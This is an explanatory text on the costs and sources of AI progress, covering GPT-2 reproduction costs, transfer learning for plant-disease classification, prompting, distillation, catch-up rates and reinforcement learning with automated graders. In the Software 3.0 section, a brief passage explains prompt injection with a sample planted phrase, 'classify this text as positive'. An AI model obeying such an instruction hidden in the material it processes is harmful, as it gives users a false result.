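The cost of training a model as good as the largest GPT-2 reflects changes in all the inputs. In a January 2026 statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Karpathy said that OpenAI trained the original in 2019 for about $43,000 and that he could now reach the same score on CORE, an average over 22 tests, for about $73. That is a 600-fold fall in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year. In 2024 he had reproduced the model for $672, on eight H100s that together cost $28 an hour, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*.

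Gundlach split the fall in cost to 2024 into three factors. He started from $50,000, the top of his range for the original cost, and divided by 10 for cheaper hardware and by 3 for fewer FLOP, which gave about $1,670. The actual cost was $672, and he attributed the remaining factor to better use of the chips. He gave that factor as 2.25, but his own numbers give 2.5. Starting from Karpathy's $43,000 gives 2.1.

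The hardware factor needs a bigger correction. Gundlach divided each chip's peak speed by its hourly price: 420 trillion operations a second for $8 on Google's TPU v3, and 1,979 trillion for $3.44 on the H100. Both speeds are for 16-bit bfloat16 numbers. But Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100* page marks the Nvidia figure as "with sparsity", meaning it applies only when the chip can skip many multiplications by zero. Ordinary training gets half that speed, about 990 trillion. Google Cloud's current documentation, *TPU v3*, gives 123 trillion per chip, or 492 trillion for a four-chip device. With these figures, hardware became about 5 times cheaper per operation, not 10.

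The total fall from $43,000 to $672 is 64-fold. Dividing that by 5 for hardware and by 3 for FLOP leaves a factor of about 4.3, almost twice Gundlach's figure.

The starting cost is also uncertain. Karpathy wrote that OpenAI had used 32 TPU v3 "chips" and priced each at $8 an hour. The Register's *Meet TPU 3.0* (2018) reported four chips to a device, and Gundlach's appendix gives $8 an hour as the price of a whole device. If the 32 were chips rather than devices, OpenAI rented eight devices and the run cost about $10,800. The fall to 2024 is then only 16-fold, and the remainder shrinks to about 1.1.

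The remainder should reflect how much of its peak speed each machine achieved, which can be checked independently. The 2019 run used about 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP if OpenAI trained 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, as Karpathy believes.

| | 2019 | 2024 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $43,000 (or $10,800) | $672 | $73 |
| Hours | 168 | 24 | 3.04 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | about 9 × 10²⁰ | about 2.7 × 10²⁰ | 4.3 × 10¹⁹ |
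| Share of peak speed achieved | 9% (or 38%) | 39% | 50% |

A share of 38% would be much more typical of a large run than 9%, which favours the lower cost. This evidence is weak, though, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many times GPT-2 passed over its training text. Published claims range from 12 to 100 passes, and Karpathy's token count implies about 10. With 20 passes, the shares for 2019 would be about 20% and 80%. The remainder could therefore be anywhere from negligible to more than fourfold, which is too uncertain to assign a precise percentage to each cause.

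The fall in cost from 2024 to 2026 is easier to break down, because both runs used eight H100s. The price of the machine dropped from $28 to about $24 an hour, a factor of 1.2. The number of FLOP fell about 6.2-fold, based on the count for the January run in *nanochat*'s documentation on Mintlify. Better use of the chips accounts for the remaining factor of 1.3. The 6.2 is approximate because the two runs had to match GPT-2 on different tests, HellaSwag in 2024 and CORE in 2026.

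According to Karpathy, many of the changes in the 2026 run came from the speedrun, so at least some of the competition's tricks work on a more capable model. In March 2026 a contributor to *nanochat* cut the time further, from 2.76 to 2.02 hours, by switching the training text to a collection called ClimbMix. The new data explains only part of this 1.4-fold saving, because the earlier run had beaten GPT-2's score by a wider margin.

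### Why there is no single percentage

Compute, algorithms and data multiply one another, so there is no unique way to divide the result among them. Ho and colleagues estimated that from 2014 to 2023 developers' compute grew about a million-fold while their methods became 22,000 times more efficient. Effective compute, the product of the two, would have been 99.995% lower in 2023 without the better methods and 99.9999% lower without the extra compute. Using logarithms makes the shares add up to 100%, with 58% for compute and 42% for algorithms, but those figures describe one period and one set of estimates.

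The share of progress that algorithms explain depends on the starting model. Ho and colleagues also calculated Shapley values, which average each input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could have been added. They found that algorithms explain about 19% of the improvement in predicting text between a 2012 recurrent network (a simpler relative of the LSTM) and GPT-3. The share is 11% when the starting model is a 2016 LSTM and 7% when it is a 2018 Transformer.

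The shares credited to data and algorithms also depend on which is changed first. If both of Patel and Han's separate gains start from the 2019 combination, changing the data first gives a 12-fold gain and leaves only about 1.25-fold for the recipes, so data gets 92% of the logarithmic gain. Changing the recipes first gives 3.7-fold and leaves about 4-fold for data, whose share falls to 52%. Data accounts for more of the gain in either order at this scale and on these tests, which is probably as much as the experiment can establish.

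Whether we measure any algorithmic progress at all can depend on the reference model. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of ever larger Transformers that all use the same sparse design. These models appear to become 63% more efficient every year compared with LSTMs, but they stay about twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, which gives a rate of progress of zero. The algorithm never changes in this example, and the 63% comes entirely from the assumed fourfold yearly growth in compute.

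Forecasters often multiply the growth in compute by a fixed rate of software progress, such as the threefold yearly gain implied by Ho's 2024 estimate. If much of that rate comes from designs that help more in larger runs, it would fall when compute growth slowed, even if researchers kept finding small improvements at the same pace. Gains from better data might slow less, since a lab can improve its text without a larger run, but nobody has yet measured this at the scale of the leading models.

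## Building on a model that someone else has trained

A team that cannot afford a large training run can start from weights that another organisation has trained. Researchers call this transfer learning. The team benefits from the data, compute and algorithms used in the first run, and has to supply only what is specific to its task.

### Why training on one task helps with another

A program that recognises plant diseases needs to detect edges and colours, as AlexNet's first layer did, to find things like the border of a spot on a leaf. Later layers combine edges and colours into textures and shapes, which are also useful for many tasks, and the last layers are the most specific to the categories the network was first trained to recognise. The usual method, according to the review *Role of Internet of Things and Deep Learning Techniques in Plant Disease*, is therefore to train a network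 on a large collection of pictures, save its weights, and then train only the last few layers on pictures of diseased plants.

The first training run does not need labels. Meta trained its DINO networks on hundreds of millions of unlabelled web pictures. Two copies of the network receive different crops of one picture, and the loss falls as their outputs become more alike. Two crops of a dog differ in position and framing but share fur and shape, so the network learns to describe the fur and shape. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that a simple classifier using the unchanged network's outputs correctly identified 89.8% of test photographs from iNaturalist 2021, a collection that covers 10,000 species.

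Reusing a trained model requires fewer labelled examples because there are fewer weights to set. The large version of DINOv2, an earlier network in the family, has about 300 million weights and turns each picture into 1,024 numbers. A classifier that chooses among 65 diseases by taking weighted sums of those numbers has only 65 × 1,024 + 65 = 66,625 weights. It is also easier to train, because its loss has only one valley, so gradient descent reaches the same result from any starting point.

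### Sorting plant diseases by four methods

In *AgriPath*, Mooraj, Pantazopoulos and Suglia (2026) compared several kinds of reuse on one task. They assembled 28,482 photographs of 65 combinations of crop and disease, such as tomato with bacterial spot, and used about 22,800 for training. Some photographs show a single leaf on a plain laboratory background and others plants in a field.

*Background Bias Assessment and Mitigation in Plant Disease Detection Using EfficientNet-B0 with Image Processing* (2026) compares two networks on a set of plant photographs. The one that started from random weights got 80.67% of the test images right, and the one that started from pretrained weights got 99.13%. The networks also had different designs, so pretraining may not explain the whole gap.

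**Training a small classifier on the model's outputs.** This needs only a few changes to the sixteen-line digit script. The `data` line has to load colour photographs at 224 × 224 pixels, and these lines replace the model and the optimiser:

```python
backbone = torch.hub.load("facebookresearch/dinov2", "dinov2_vitl14")
backbone.requires_grad_(False)
model = nn.Sequential(backbone, nn.Linear(1024, 65))
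optimizer = torch.optim.SGD(model[1].parameters(), lr=0.1)
```

The first line downloads DINOv2 and the second freezes its weights, so training adjusts only the new `Linear` layer. A frozen network always gives the same outputs for the same picture, so a programmer can compute them once and store them. In *Backbone diversity beats text supervision*, El Karch, Natij and colleagues (2026) did this for a whole dataset in 5 to 20 minutes per network on a gaming graphics card. Each classifier then took 7 to 15 seconds to train.

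**Fine-tuning.** Without the second line of the code, and with all the parameters passed to the optimiser, training adjusts the whole network. The learning rate then has to be much smaller, because the first updates come from an untrained classifier and would otherwise damage the features that made the network worth reusing.

Fine-tuning a large model takes a lot of memory. At 16 bytes per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters needs 112 gigabytes. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of this by freezing each weight matrix W and training two thin matrices whose product it adds to W:

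W′ = W + B × A

A 4,000 × 4,000 matrix W has 16 million weights. If B is 4,000 × 16 and A is 16 × 4,000, training adjusts only 128,000 numbers, 0.8% as many. The 7 billion frozen weights take up 14 gigabytes in 16-bit form.

**Prompting.** The developer writes an instruction for a model that accepts pictures and text. A few lines of code send the model each photograph with the instruction and match the reply to a disease name. The developer does no training and needs labelled examples only for testing.

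Mooraj and colleagues measured performance by macro-F1. For each disease, precision (P) is the share of the model's diagnoses of that disease that are right, and recall (R) is the share of real cases the model finds. F1 is 2PR / (P + R), and macro-F1 is the average F1 over all 65 classes, given here on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Method | Labelled photographs used in training | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
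| Random guessing | 0 | 1.9 |
| CLIP, matching pictures to written descriptions | 0 | 14.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, prompted with four options | 0 | 66.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fine-tuned with LoRA | about 22,800 | 90.5 |
| Small classifier on frozen CLIP outputs | about 22,800 | 91.1 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, last stage fine-tuned | about 22,800 | 92.9 |

CLIP is an OpenAI network that learned to match pictures with their captions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B is an Alibaba model that answers questions about pictures, and ConvNeXt-Tiny is a small convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet. The two CLIP rows use the same picture features, which capture the signs of disease. CLIP scored only 14.3 in one row because it lacked the link between those signs and the disease names, which the small classifier learned from the labels. Qwen's features were also nearly good enough, since it scored 89.9 when the researchers froze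 its vision part and fine-tuned only the language part.

The score of 66.9 makes prompting look better than it is, because the prompt offered four candidates while the other methods had to choose among all 65. But the table understates what large models add on field photographs, where the fine-tuned Qwen model scored 78.4 and ConvNeXt-Tiny 74.6. ConvNeXt-Tiny was better on laboratory photographs.

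No kind of reuse made up for unrepresentative training photographs. After training only on laboratory photographs, ConvNeXt-Tiny scored 97.5 on new laboratory photographs but 6.3 on field photographs, and Qwen scored 24.6 on field photographs. This is an old problem. *Using Deep Learning for Image-Based Plant Disease Detection* (Mohanty, Hughes and Salathé, 2016) adapted AlexNet to 38 classes of laboratory photographs, and Mooraj and colleagues report that the model's accuracy fell to just above 31% on field photographs.

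A model with no task-specific training can outperform a trained one when the training photographs are unsuitable enough. In *Rethinking Plant Disease Diagnosis* (2025), a version of CLIP that only matched field pictures to descriptions of diseases scored 66.3, while a trained ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, scored 30.2.

### How many labelled photographs it takes

El Karch and colleagues varied the number of labelled examples they used from PlantWild, a set of internet photographs covering 89 classes. One of their classifiers stores a few typical feature vectors for each disease and picks the disease whose vectors are closest to the new photograph's. They also joined the outputs of DINOv2, DINOv3 and CLIP into one list of 2,816 numbers and trained a slightly larger classifier on it.

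| Labelled photographs per disease | Accuracy with DINOv2 | Accuracy with three networks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.8% | – |
| 4 | 42.6% | 49.9% |
| 8 | 54.9% | 57.9% |
| 16 | 62.4% | 68.1% |
| All (about 147 on average) | 75.2% | 80.2% |

Random guessing would be about 1% accurate. The three networks did better together because their outputs capture different features. DINOv2 and DINOv3 were best on rusts, mildews and leaf spots, where fine texture matters, while CLIP was best on five classes that depend more on recognising the plant. Padding DINOv2's output to the combined length with copies of itself left the accuracy unchanged, so the extra length alone did not help.

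Much higher figures are possible on easier photographs. Das, Afreen and colleagues (2026), in *A100*, fine-tuned a network pretrained on ImageNet to recognise 44 diseases of five crops. It reached 83.9% with 418 labelled photographs (about 9.5 per disease), 94.8% with about 4,200 and 99.0% with 41,595. They split one collection at random into training and test sets, so photographs from the same field could appear in both, which probably raised all three figures.

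Das and colleagues also pretrained the same network on 3 million unlabelled plant photographs before fine-tuning it. The results were then 86.1%, 95.9% and 99.0%, so specialised pretraining helped when labels were scarce and made no difference when they were plentiful. The pretraining data also has to be broad. In a second task, recognising 32 crops from 9,136 labelled photographs, a model pretrained on 2.5 million wheat pictures reached 83.9%, well below the 95.2% from standard ImageNet pretraining.

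### When a small purpose-trained model is better

The most common reason to avoid a large general model is the compute each use takes. ConvNeXt-Tiny needs about 9 × 10⁹ FLOP to classify a 224 × 224 picture. Qwen2.5-VL-7B turns the same picture into 64 tokens, and at 2 FLOP per weight per token, its language part alone needs about 9 × 10¹¹ FLOP to process them, or 100 times as much, not counting the prompt or the reply.

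Large models are getting cheaper to use. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and late 2025. They attribute about 3-fold a year to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition. The rate varied widely, and on a test of hard science questions the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. But the cost of running the newest models on the tests stayed flat or rose, because they are larger and write longer chains of reasoning.

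Trained models were also well ahead in accuracy on fixed sets of categories at the end of 2025. In *Are vision-language models ready to zero-shot replace supervised classification models in agriculture?* (2025), Ranario and Earles used 26 farming datasets with 121 classes. A small network fine-tuned separately for each dataset got over 95% right on every one. The best prompted model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, averaged about 62% with multiple-choice questions, though newer models may have narrowed this gap. In *Fusing Perceptual Vision Experts with Multimodal LLMs for Explainable Plant Disease Diagnosis* (2026), Google's small Gemma 4 E4B model got 68.5% on PlantDoc, a small set of field photographs, against 63.9% for ConvNeXt-Tiny, a lead of about 12 of the 252 test images. El Karch and colleagues averaged 77% on PlantDoc with a classifier on frozen features, so even there a little training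 on labelled examples was worthwhile.

Privacy is another reason. A farmer, hospital or company that runs the model on its own machine does not have to send pictures to a provider. Some large models can now run this way because developers can store each weight in fewer bits, a technique called quantisation. Seven billion weights take 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. *PlantVLM-Edge* (2026) describes compressed models that diagnose crops on the user's own device. It also cites a benchmark on which fine-tuning raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 5.9% to 91.8%, so a team that wants a private model usually has to fine-tune it too.

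General features can also fail on pictures unlike anything in the original training set. *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?* (2025) found that DINOv3 beat a model pretrained on medical images when tested on chest X-rays, but did no better than a generic ResNet-50 on microscope slides of tissue. Models pretrained on such slides clearly beat both. *Challenging DINOv3 Foundation Model under Low Inter-Class Variability* (2025) found that DINOv3 could not tell apart three similar views of the fetal brain in ultrasound scans until the researchers pretrained it on ultrasound.

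### Tables of data

Gradient-boosted decision trees were for many years the usual choice for spreadsheets and database tables. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the columns, and boosting adds trees one after another, fitting each one to the errors that remain. If the trees so far predict $300,000 for a house that sold for $340,000, the next tree is trained to predict the missing $40,000. Neural networks had less to offer here because tables don't share building blocks the way photographs share edges, and the columns of a bank's table mean nothing in a hospital's.

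Boosted trees no longer lead on small and medium tables. *TabArena* (2025) compared 16 models on 51 datasets, chosen from 1,053, in about 25 million runs. Newer neural networks matched or beat boosted trees, as did pretrained models on small datasets. Combining several models improved results further.

The strongest results on tabular data now come from reusing a pretrained model. TabPFN is a Transformer pretrained on a huge number of artificial tables. A user gives it the labelled rows along with the rows to predict, and it fills in the answers without any change to its weights. Its developers report in *TabPFN-3* (2026) that the strongest version beat every competitor outside the TabPFN family, including tuned trees, by more than 200 Elo points on TabArena's datasets. A 200-point lead in Elo, a rating system from chess, means winning about 76% of head-to-head comparisons, though the margin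 of each win may be small. The datasets had at most 100,000 rows, so the result may not hold for larger tables. Boosted trees also still run with little compute and no GPU.

### Software 3.0

Karpathy presented Software 3.0, his term for programming by prompt, in the talk *Software Is Changing (Again)* at an event of the start-up investor Y Combinator on 17 June 2025. He compared three ways to decide whether a piece of writing is positive or negative. A programmer can write rules in Python, train a network on labelled examples, or give a language model an instruction in English, perhaps with a few examples. With the last method, the weights stay fixed and the prompt determines what the model computes, so he regards the prompt as the program.

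*What's Software 3.0?*, a summary on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, concludes that "suddenly everyone is a programmer". This reasonably describes how easy it is to get a first version working. Getting a reliable one is harder, because a prompt lacks some useful properties of ordinary code.

Small changes in the prompt can change the result a great deal. With a plain instruction, no model that Mooraj and colleagues tested scored above 4, but a prompt with four options brought Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 66.9. Some of that gain came from having fewer candidates, but the format of the reply also mattered. Unusable replies included invented labels such as "icelandic raspberry" and answers too vague to match one disease, and 39.7% were blank. Ranario and Earles saw a similar effect when they let models answer in a sentence. Gemini 3 Pro scored 22% by text matching and 30% when another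 model judged whether two names meant the same disease. Examples in the prompt help, and five of them brought a much smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to 42% on the same kind of question.

A prompt also depends on the exact weights it was written for. If the provider replaces the model, the program changes even though nobody has edited it, and the new model may fail to follow an instruction that the old one followed. Providers also withdraw old models, as Gundlach and colleagues noticed when cheap suppliers dropped out of their price records. A developer can reduce these risks by testing the prompt on a fixed set of labelled examples after every change, or by downloading a model with public weights.

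Karpathy also noted that models make mistakes almost no person would make, such as answering that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and that they are open to prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction in the material the model processes. A model may label a review positive because it contains the words "classify this text as positive", since the program and the data reach the model as one stream of text. He did not expect prompts to replace the older methods, and advised new programmers to learn all three.

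### Distillation

Developers can also use a finished model to train a smaller one. In distillation, the small model (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of the large one (the teacher). Suppose a photograph has the label "early blight", and the teacher gives early blight a probability of 0.70, late blight 0.28 and healthy 0.02. The student minimises

loss = −(0.70 ln p₁ + 0.28 ln p₂ + 0.02 ln p₃)

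where p₁ to p₃ are its own probabilities. The label alone would tell the student only that the answer is early blight. The teacher's numbers also tell it that this leaf looks a good deal like late blight and nothing like a healthy plant, so each example carries more information. If the teacher's owner does not release probabilities, developers can train on its written answers.

Distillation can save a lot of compute. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which was distilled from Google's 2018 language model BERT and kept 97% of its performance with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute. That 3% is in addition to the compute used to train BERT, so the saving goes to developers who start from a model that has already been trained.

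### How quickly others catch up

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, published *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* in December 2025. The paper estimates that the compute needed to match an earlier capability fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year from 2023 to 2025. This differs from progress at the frontier because developers who are catching up can copy methods, learn from a stronger model's outputs, and know in advance that the goal is reachable.

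Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, averages ten benchmarks into an index. For each threshold on that index (5, 10, 15 and so on), MIRI's researcher listed the models that reached it with less training compute than any before them, and fitted a line to the logarithm of their compute over time. The median slope gives a 16-fold fall in compute per year, and a weighted average gives 57-fold, which the title rounds up.

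The slopes ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, which is a reason for caution about the method. The steepest slope is for the threshold of 45, which xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to reach. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet about a week later, with a similar score and far less estimated compute, but nobody had discovered a tenfold improvement in that week. Leaving out this threshold cuts the weighted average from 57-fold to about 25-fold but barely changes the median.

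The full post and its comments raise other weaknesses:

- The method keeps only the cheapest model at each level, so a mistaken low estimate of compute can set the trend.
- Many later models reason at length before answering. They use more compute on every question, and the estimate counts only training.
- Later developers may have tuned their models to the ten benchmarks, or trained on text that contained the answers.
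- Some scores for older models are estimates whose basis is unclear.

Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B. The newer model took about a tenth of the training compute and scored higher, but it cost more to use because it generated far more tokens per answer.

The researcher's overall judgment was a fall of 20-fold a year, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 200-fold. Epoch AI's similar analysis had a median of about 10-fold, and its researchers considered the method unreliable. The exact rate is very uncertain, but it seems likely to be well above the 3-fold that forecasters took from older pretraining data, if only because that figure leaves out post-training and distillation.

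### Who can produce capabilities

These rates determine how long a small team has to wait for an ability that a leading company already has. If the company used k times the small team's compute, and the compute needed falls by a factor r each year, the wait is ln k / ln r years. For k = 100:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Wait |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 6.6 years |
| 3-fold | 4.2 years |
| 16-fold | 1.7 years |
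| 60-fold | 1.1 years |
| 200-fold | 0.9 years |

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model from September 2025, took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. A MIRI researcher forecast that a year later someone would match its score with about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP. At the price per FLOP that Karpathy paid for his January 2026 run, the compute would cost about $6.5 million for the original model and $320,000 for the later one, excluding staff, data and failed experiments. Many universities, small companies, governments and criminal groups could pay $320,000. Epoch AI points out that any ability to help novices build biological weapons would spread in the same way.

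Most teams will not train a model even at that price, because adapting one is much cheaper. El Karch and colleagues ran all 118 experiments in under eight hours on one gaming graphics card. Karpathy compares Hugging Face to GitHub, since people publish adapted versions of a shared image generator much as programmers publish changes to shared code.

Few organizations do the large training runs. Karpathy likens the leading labs to electricity companies, which pay for the grid and then charge by the meter. When several models failed at once in June 2025, people who relied on them could not work, and he called this an "intelligence brownout". He noted that customers can switch between models more easily than between power stations. But providers can choose their customers, and the MIRI post mentions a report that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI employees' access to Claude. A trailing developer without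 access to a stronger model cannot distill from it.

Gains that grow with the size of the training run also favour the companies with the most compute. The paper that introduced the Transformer was public, but in the MIT experiments the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with training compute, so it helped large developers most. The catch-up estimates are based on models trained with roughly 10²³ FLOP or more, so the rates above may not hold for teams with much less compute.

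A small team's models can improve quickly even as the team falls further behind the leader. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls 16-fold a year, the leader's training compute grows fivefold a year, and the team's budget stays the same. Each year, the team then makes as much progress as the leader makes in ln 16 / (ln 16 + ln 5) ≈ 0.63 years, so it falls about four and a half months further behind.

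## Training on tasks with automatic grading

Fine-tuning and distillation train a model to reproduce answers that a person or another model has written. Many answers are much easier to check than to write. Few people can solve a hard competition math problem, but a program can compare a final number with the answer key in a fraction of a second. Reinforcement learning takes advantage of this. The developer supplies tasks and a grader, a program or model that scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely.

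Training on automatically graded tasks is part of post-training, the stages that turn a pretrained model into a useful product. It became central after September 2024, when OpenAI introduced o1, a model it had trained on maths and programming problems with checkable answers.

### One training step

Suppose the question is: "A jacket costs $80. The shop takes off 25% and then adds 10% tax. What does the customer pay?" The answer key has 66. One training step goes as follows:

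1. Sample. The model answers the question several times. It picks each token at random according to its own probabilities, so the attempts differ.
2. Score. The grader gives a reward of 1 if the final number is 66 and 0 otherwise.
3. Compare. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward. The result is the attempt's advantage.
4. Update. The program changes the weights so that attempts with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

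One of the four attempts is right, so the average reward is 0.25. In the table, P is the probability that the model gives to the whole attempt. The values of ln P are invented.

| Attempt | Answer | Reward | Advantage A | ln P | A × ln P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes off $20, adds $6 tax | 66 | 1 | 0.75 | −12 | −9.00 |
| Forgets the tax | 60 | 0 | −0.25 | −8 | 2.00 |
| Takes off 15% in one step | 68 | 0 | −0.25 | −11 | 2.75 |
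| Adds tax to the discount | 22 | 0 | −0.25 | −10 | 2.50 |

The loss is minus the average of the last column:

loss = −(1/4) × (−9.00 + 2.00 + 2.75 + 2.50) ≈ 0.44

If an update raises ln P for the right attempt from −12 to −11, making it 2.7 times as probable, the loss falls to 0.25. Backpropagation finds the direction of such a change as before. The loss is the same as in pretraining, except that it is applied to text the model wrote and each attempt is weighted by its advantage. The sign of the advantage determines whether training makes the attempt more or less probable.

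If all four attempts are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The reward applies to the whole attempt, so if an attempt contains a muddled step but reaches the right answer, training makes that step more probable too. Training uses many questions and attempts so that such errors average out.

An older method, PPO, estimates the expected reward with a second network, usually about as large as the model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) replaced that network with the group's average reward and called the method GRPO. Full GRPO also divides each advantage by the spread of rewards in the group, limits how much one batch can change the model, and penalises drift from a recent copy of it. The script *chat_rl.py* in Karpathy's nanochat project leaves out all three and uses the simple version above.

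### Results from a small run and a large one

Nanochat trains on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Each step uses 16 attempts at each of 16 problems, 256 in all, and one pass through the 7,473 training problems takes 467 steps. In the run that *nanochat* documents, the score on the 1,319 test problems rose from 4.55% to 7.58%, or from 60 correct answers to 100.

*Reinforcement learning*, a chapter in an online guide to nanochat, describes the same step on a larger, 32-layer version. The step took an hour and three quarters and raised the score from 13% to 19%, and the whole exercise cost just under $50. The chapter also reports how often the model solved a problem within a given number of random tries, measured on 400 test problems. With one try, the rate rose from 6.75% to 19.5%, and with eight tries from 27.5% to about 39%. The one-try rate nearly tripled while the eight-try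 rate rose by less than half, so the model mostly became more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

After step 360, all these rates fell. The author did not know why, but suggested the model might be fitting too closely to its own output or recalling memorised answers from earlier training. The author kept the version from step 360, which did best on those test problems, so the final 19% is probably slightly too high.

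The best-documented large case is DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a first version, R1-Zero, which was trained directly from the pretrained DeepSeek-V3 without worked solutions. Its reward depended only on whether the final answer was right and whether the reasoning and the answer were in the required format. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts.

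During training, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, a math competition for strong American high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. Nobody had given it examples of rechecking its work. Attempts that included rechecking presumably succeeded more often, so training made them more frequent.

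The DeepSeek team acknowledges that the pretraining text may have included reworded versions of some AIME questions. But R1-Zero also scored 88.1% on a Chinese olympiad held after the team had finished collecting text, so memorised questions cannot explain most of the gain. Pretraining did give the model much to build on, since the text included a great deal of mathematics and code, and some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models.

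The run took 512 GPUs about 198 hours. At $2 per GPU-hour that is $202,000, excluding pretraining and earlier experiments. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) put the run's compute at 3.75% of what DeepSeek had used for pretraining, in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*.

### Whether training finds new solutions

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new or only makes it choose more consistently among answers it already had. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied this in chess, where a program can check every move. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on lines of possible moves, and then trained them on puzzles with reinforcement learning, giving a reward of 1 only if every move in the solution was right.

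On easy chess puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes brought out correct moves the model had almost never chosen, but it also strengthened wrong ones. The share of puzzles solved on the first try rose steadily, while for the larger models the share solved at least once in sixteen tries stayed nearly flat. This matches the pattern in nanochat and suggests that most of the gain comes from more reliably finding solutions the model could already reach, with some discovery on hard problems. Chess models have only a few dozen plausible moves at each turn, so this balance may differ for language models.

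### What an environment contains

A maths question needs only an answer key. To practise office work or programming, a model needs somewhere to act. An environment is the set of actions open to the model, together with the software that determines what each action does. A task adds an instruction and a grader. For Epoch AI's newsletter in January 2026, Barber and Denain gathered the views of 18 people at AI labs and at companies that build environments. Their examples include these:

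| Environment | Task | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| A code repository with failing tests | Fix the bug | Runs the tests |
| An imitation of Airbnb's website | Find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for given dates | Checks the answer |
| An imitation of Excel | Build a table of revenue by region | Compares the result with a reference solution |

Training on automatically graded tasks brings back a lot of conventional code. If a task uses an imitation website, someone has to write the site, fill it with listings and prices, and make sure it returns to the same state before every attempt. Graders are often ordinary programs too. DeepSeek's training system included a code runner, an answer matcher and a format checker. These were slow, so the engineers ran them while the model was still producing attempts.

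Making a good grader can take a lot of work. DeepSeek collected 7,655 competition programming problems whose official tests were not public, and had a language model write programs that generated test inputs. The team then discarded tests that known correct solutions failed and kept those that caught known wrong solutions.

A task's difficulty also matters, because a group of attempts with identical scores has no effect on the model. If the model succeeds 2% of the time, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98¹⁶ ≈ 28% in 16 attempts and 1 − 0.98⁶⁴ ≈ 73% in 64. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a success rate of at least 2% to 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. Once the rate reaches about 70%, a developer might drop the task for harder ones.

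### The market for environments

An imitation website costs around $20,000, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, and one interviewee mentioned a price of about $300,000 for a high-quality copy of a product as complex as Slack. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000 each, though a complex software task occasionally costs $20,000. Contracts are often worth six or seven figures a quarter. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive rights.

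DeepSeek had about 80,000 automatically graded questions. Buying them at $200 each would have cost $16 million, nearly 80 times as much as the compute for R1-Zero. The team could avoid this expense because exams, programming contests and puzzle sites had already produced many questions with checkable answers, but no comparable supply exists for office work.

Spending on compute per task has also grown. R1-Zero's training run used about $2.50 of compute per question. Mechanize, a company that builds environments, estimates that labs now spend around $2,400 on compute for each task, so a badly made task wastes more money in compute than it cost to buy. Mechanize benefits if buyers believe this, but longer tasks and larger runs make a big increase plausible.

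Four kinds of organisation build environments: specialised start-ups, established suppliers of labelled data, AI labs and software companies. The main advantage of data suppliers such as Surge and Mercor is that they can find workers quickly. Labs use their own teams, which keeps their training plans private. Software companies such as Salesforce know their own products best, and some have formed partnerships with labs. Interviewees found it easier to recruit experts than to manage them and check their work. One complained that many imitation websites are buggy and useless because people let a model write them and don't check the result.

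In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and training in 2026 was about $19 billion, so environments are still a small part of the cost of developing a model.

### Specifying and verifying

In *Verifiability*, Karpathy (2025) extended his argument about Software 2.0 into a forecast about jobs. He argued that in the 1980s the best predictor of whether computers would take over a task was whether someone could write down the steps, as with bookkeeping. He thinks the best predictor for trained models is whether an automatic process can score attempts.

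He expects models to improve fast at skills that can be scored automatically, such as mathematics and programming, and perhaps to pass the best human experts. Other skills have to come from imitating people or from generalisation, where practice on one task happens to help with another. This would explain why models can be excellent at one thing and mediocre at something that seems easier.

Essay writing meets two of his three conditions. A model can start over any number of times and make many attempts efficiently, but no program can check whether an argument is insightful. DeepSeek used a model as the grader for such work. It had DeepSeek-V3 compare pairs of answers to the same request, four times per pair, and kept the pairs with a clear winner. It then trained a reward model on 66,000 of these pairs to score any answer.

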